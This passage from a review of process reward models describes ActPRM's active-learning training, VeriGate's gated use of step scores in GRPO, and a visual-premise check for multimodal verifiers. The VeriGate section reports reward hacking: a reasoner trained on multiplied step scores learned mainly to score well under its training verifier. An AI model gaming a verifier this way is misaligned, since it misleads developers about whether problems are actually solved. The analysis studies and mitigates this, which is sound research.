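Uncertainty can also guide the training of the verifier. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a step verifier, ActPRM, by collecting labels only where its predictions were uncertain. They added multiple output heads to one shared model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and used a penalty like the one in *RewardUQ* to keep the heads different. Accuracy stopped improving at about 32 heads.

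For each step, ActPRM calculates the mean and standard deviation of the heads' scores. It flags the step if the mean lies between 0.05 and 0.95, which the team calls aleatoric uncertainty, or if the standard deviation is above 0.005, which they call epistemic uncertainty. If ActPRM flags any step up to the first one it predicts to be wrong, a larger model, QwQ-32B, labels the solution. The verifier trains only on these labelled solutions.

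With half of the labels for 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached a first-error F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench, matching a verifier trained on all of the labels. It scored 3.3% higher than random selection with the same number of labels. The team chose the two cut-offs from 12 combinations by their ProcessBench scores, which inflates the result a little, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

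Using both measures worked better than using either alone, and the team concludes that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty complement each other. The names are misleading, though, because the "aleatoric" test depends only on the mean score and so measures total uncertainty, including any disagreement between heads. ActPRM also treats the two kinds the same way, sending a solution for labelling if either test flags it.

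The team then applied the method to more than a million unlabelled solutions and trained a verifier that scored 75.0 on ProcessBench. That was the best result for a verifier of its size in April 2025, though the 4-billion-parameter verifier from *LeanPRM* has since reached 83.0. The team estimates that its labelling used 6% as many tokens as the labelling for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 1.5 points lower, and 20% as many as the labelling for another rival, which scored 0.7 points lower. Selecting which solutions to label explains only part of this saving. ActPRM kept about 60% of the solutions, so it avoided about 40% of the labelling, and most of the remaining saving must come from using fewer tokens per label.

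### When step scores may influence training

A developer can also limit how much a doubtful score affects the reasoner. In a common training method called GRPO, the reasoner writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a program checks each final answer and gives the solution a reward of 1 or 0. Training then favours solutions that scored above the group's average. If every solution fails, every reward equals the average and the reasoner learns nothing from it. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that this happened on 45.6% of the problems in MATH for a reasoner with 1.5 billion parameters, and on 82.9% of those in a harder set, DAPO-MATH.

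Step scores can fill the gap, but a reasoner that always trains on them may learn to get high scores from the verifier instead of solving problems. VeriGate, published in May 2026, therefore uses them only when every solution in the group has failed the answer check. If some pass and others fail, it uses only the answer check.

When the gate is open, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the solution. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows accuracy averaged over the paper's six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

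| What the reasoner trained on | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8 | – |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward per solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Step scores credited to each step | 21.7 | 27.8 (VeriGate) |

The gate made the largest difference. It raised the crude method of multiplying the scores together from 10.0 to 26.7, within about a point of VeriGate. VeriGate's advantage over training without step scores is less certain. A corrected version of GRPO that uses only the answer check averaged 26.6, and about 70% of VeriGate's gain over ordinary GRPO comes from one small benchmark, AMC. The paper's headline improvement of 20% is an average of relative gains, including 84% on AMC. The gain is 3.0 percentage points, and 1.6 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoner.

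Agrawal and colleagues also used two verifiers to score the steps in solutions to hard problems. A reasoner trained on multiplied scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 0.51 under that verifier but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training. VeriGate's reasoner averaged 0.20 under the Qwen verifier and 0.14 under Math-Shepherd. Both reasoners solved under 2% of the problems, so training on multiplied scores had mainly taught the first reasoner to score well under one verifier. The VeriGate reasoner's higher Math-Shepherd score could mean better reasoning, but it did not get more right answers on these problems.

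The gate responds to the answer check and doesn't account for the step verifier's uncertainty. It therefore opens on the hardest problems, where step scores are probably least reliable. The paper's plots show the scores matching correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but poorly on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. A second gate that closed when the step verifier's uncertainty was high might help, but the paper doesn't test one.

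To give a doubtful verifier less influence in VeriGate, a developer would have to shrink the update after the step scores are divided by their standard deviation. Reducing the scores on doubtful problems before the division would not work. If a developer multiplies every score for a problem by 0.1, the standard deviation also shrinks to a tenth, and the division cancels the change. Agrawal and colleagues prove this property and present it as protection against a reasoner that learns to inflate all its scores at once.

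### When the picture was misread

For problems with pictures, a low step score may mean bad reasoning or a misread diagram. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, separate the two with a check on the visual premises. The reasoner must state, for each step, any fact it took from the picture, such as "the radius is 2". A second model extracts its own list of facts from the picture without seeing the solution. The method then gives each of the reasoner's M claims a support score pⱼ between 0 and 1 and combines them into a reliability

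r = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M).

One unsupported claim lowers r sharply. If three claims have full support and the fourth scores 0.01, r is 0.32. Step scores run from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right). If a step relies on the picture, the method multiplies its score by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as r falls. With a factor of 0.1, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.08, which is close to neutral. Steps of pure algebra keep their scores.

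On VisualProcessBench, a set of human-marked steps from problems with pictures, adding the method raised F1 from 67.1 to 68.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 58.5 to 65.5 for Qwen3-VL-235B. These gains probably came from the extracted facts, which the verifiers also received as evidence. The reduced scores can't explain the gains, because multiplying a score by a positive factor never changes its sign, and the sign decides whether the step counts as correct. In a separate test with the team's own 7-billion-parameter verifier, F1 fell from 67.5 to 62.1 without the facts and to 59.8 when the team shuffled them.

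The reduced scores can matter when a verifier ranks whole solutions. When choosing among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, the team's verifier reached 41.7% accuracy, compared with 41.4% for an earlier verifier, VisualPRM. With solutions from the 38-billion-parameter version of the model, the two verifiers reached 55.2% and 50.7%, respectively. They were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much reducing the scores contributed.

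A neutral score is appropriate when it is unclear what the picture shows. But r is low whenever the two models disagree, and either could have misread the picture. If the reasoner misread it, the step rests on a false premise and deserves a low score. In that case, the method correctly lowers a mistaken approval from 0.8 to 0.08, but it also raises a correct rejection from −0.8 to −0.08, which moves a bad solution up the ranking. A third reading of the picture could show which model was wrong.

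Wang and colleagues name two other weaknesses. The method calculates one reliability for the whole solution, so a single misread label also weakens the scores of steps that used other parts of the picture correctly. It also depends on the reasoner to report which steps use the picture, so a step that relies on an unreported visual fact keeps its full score.
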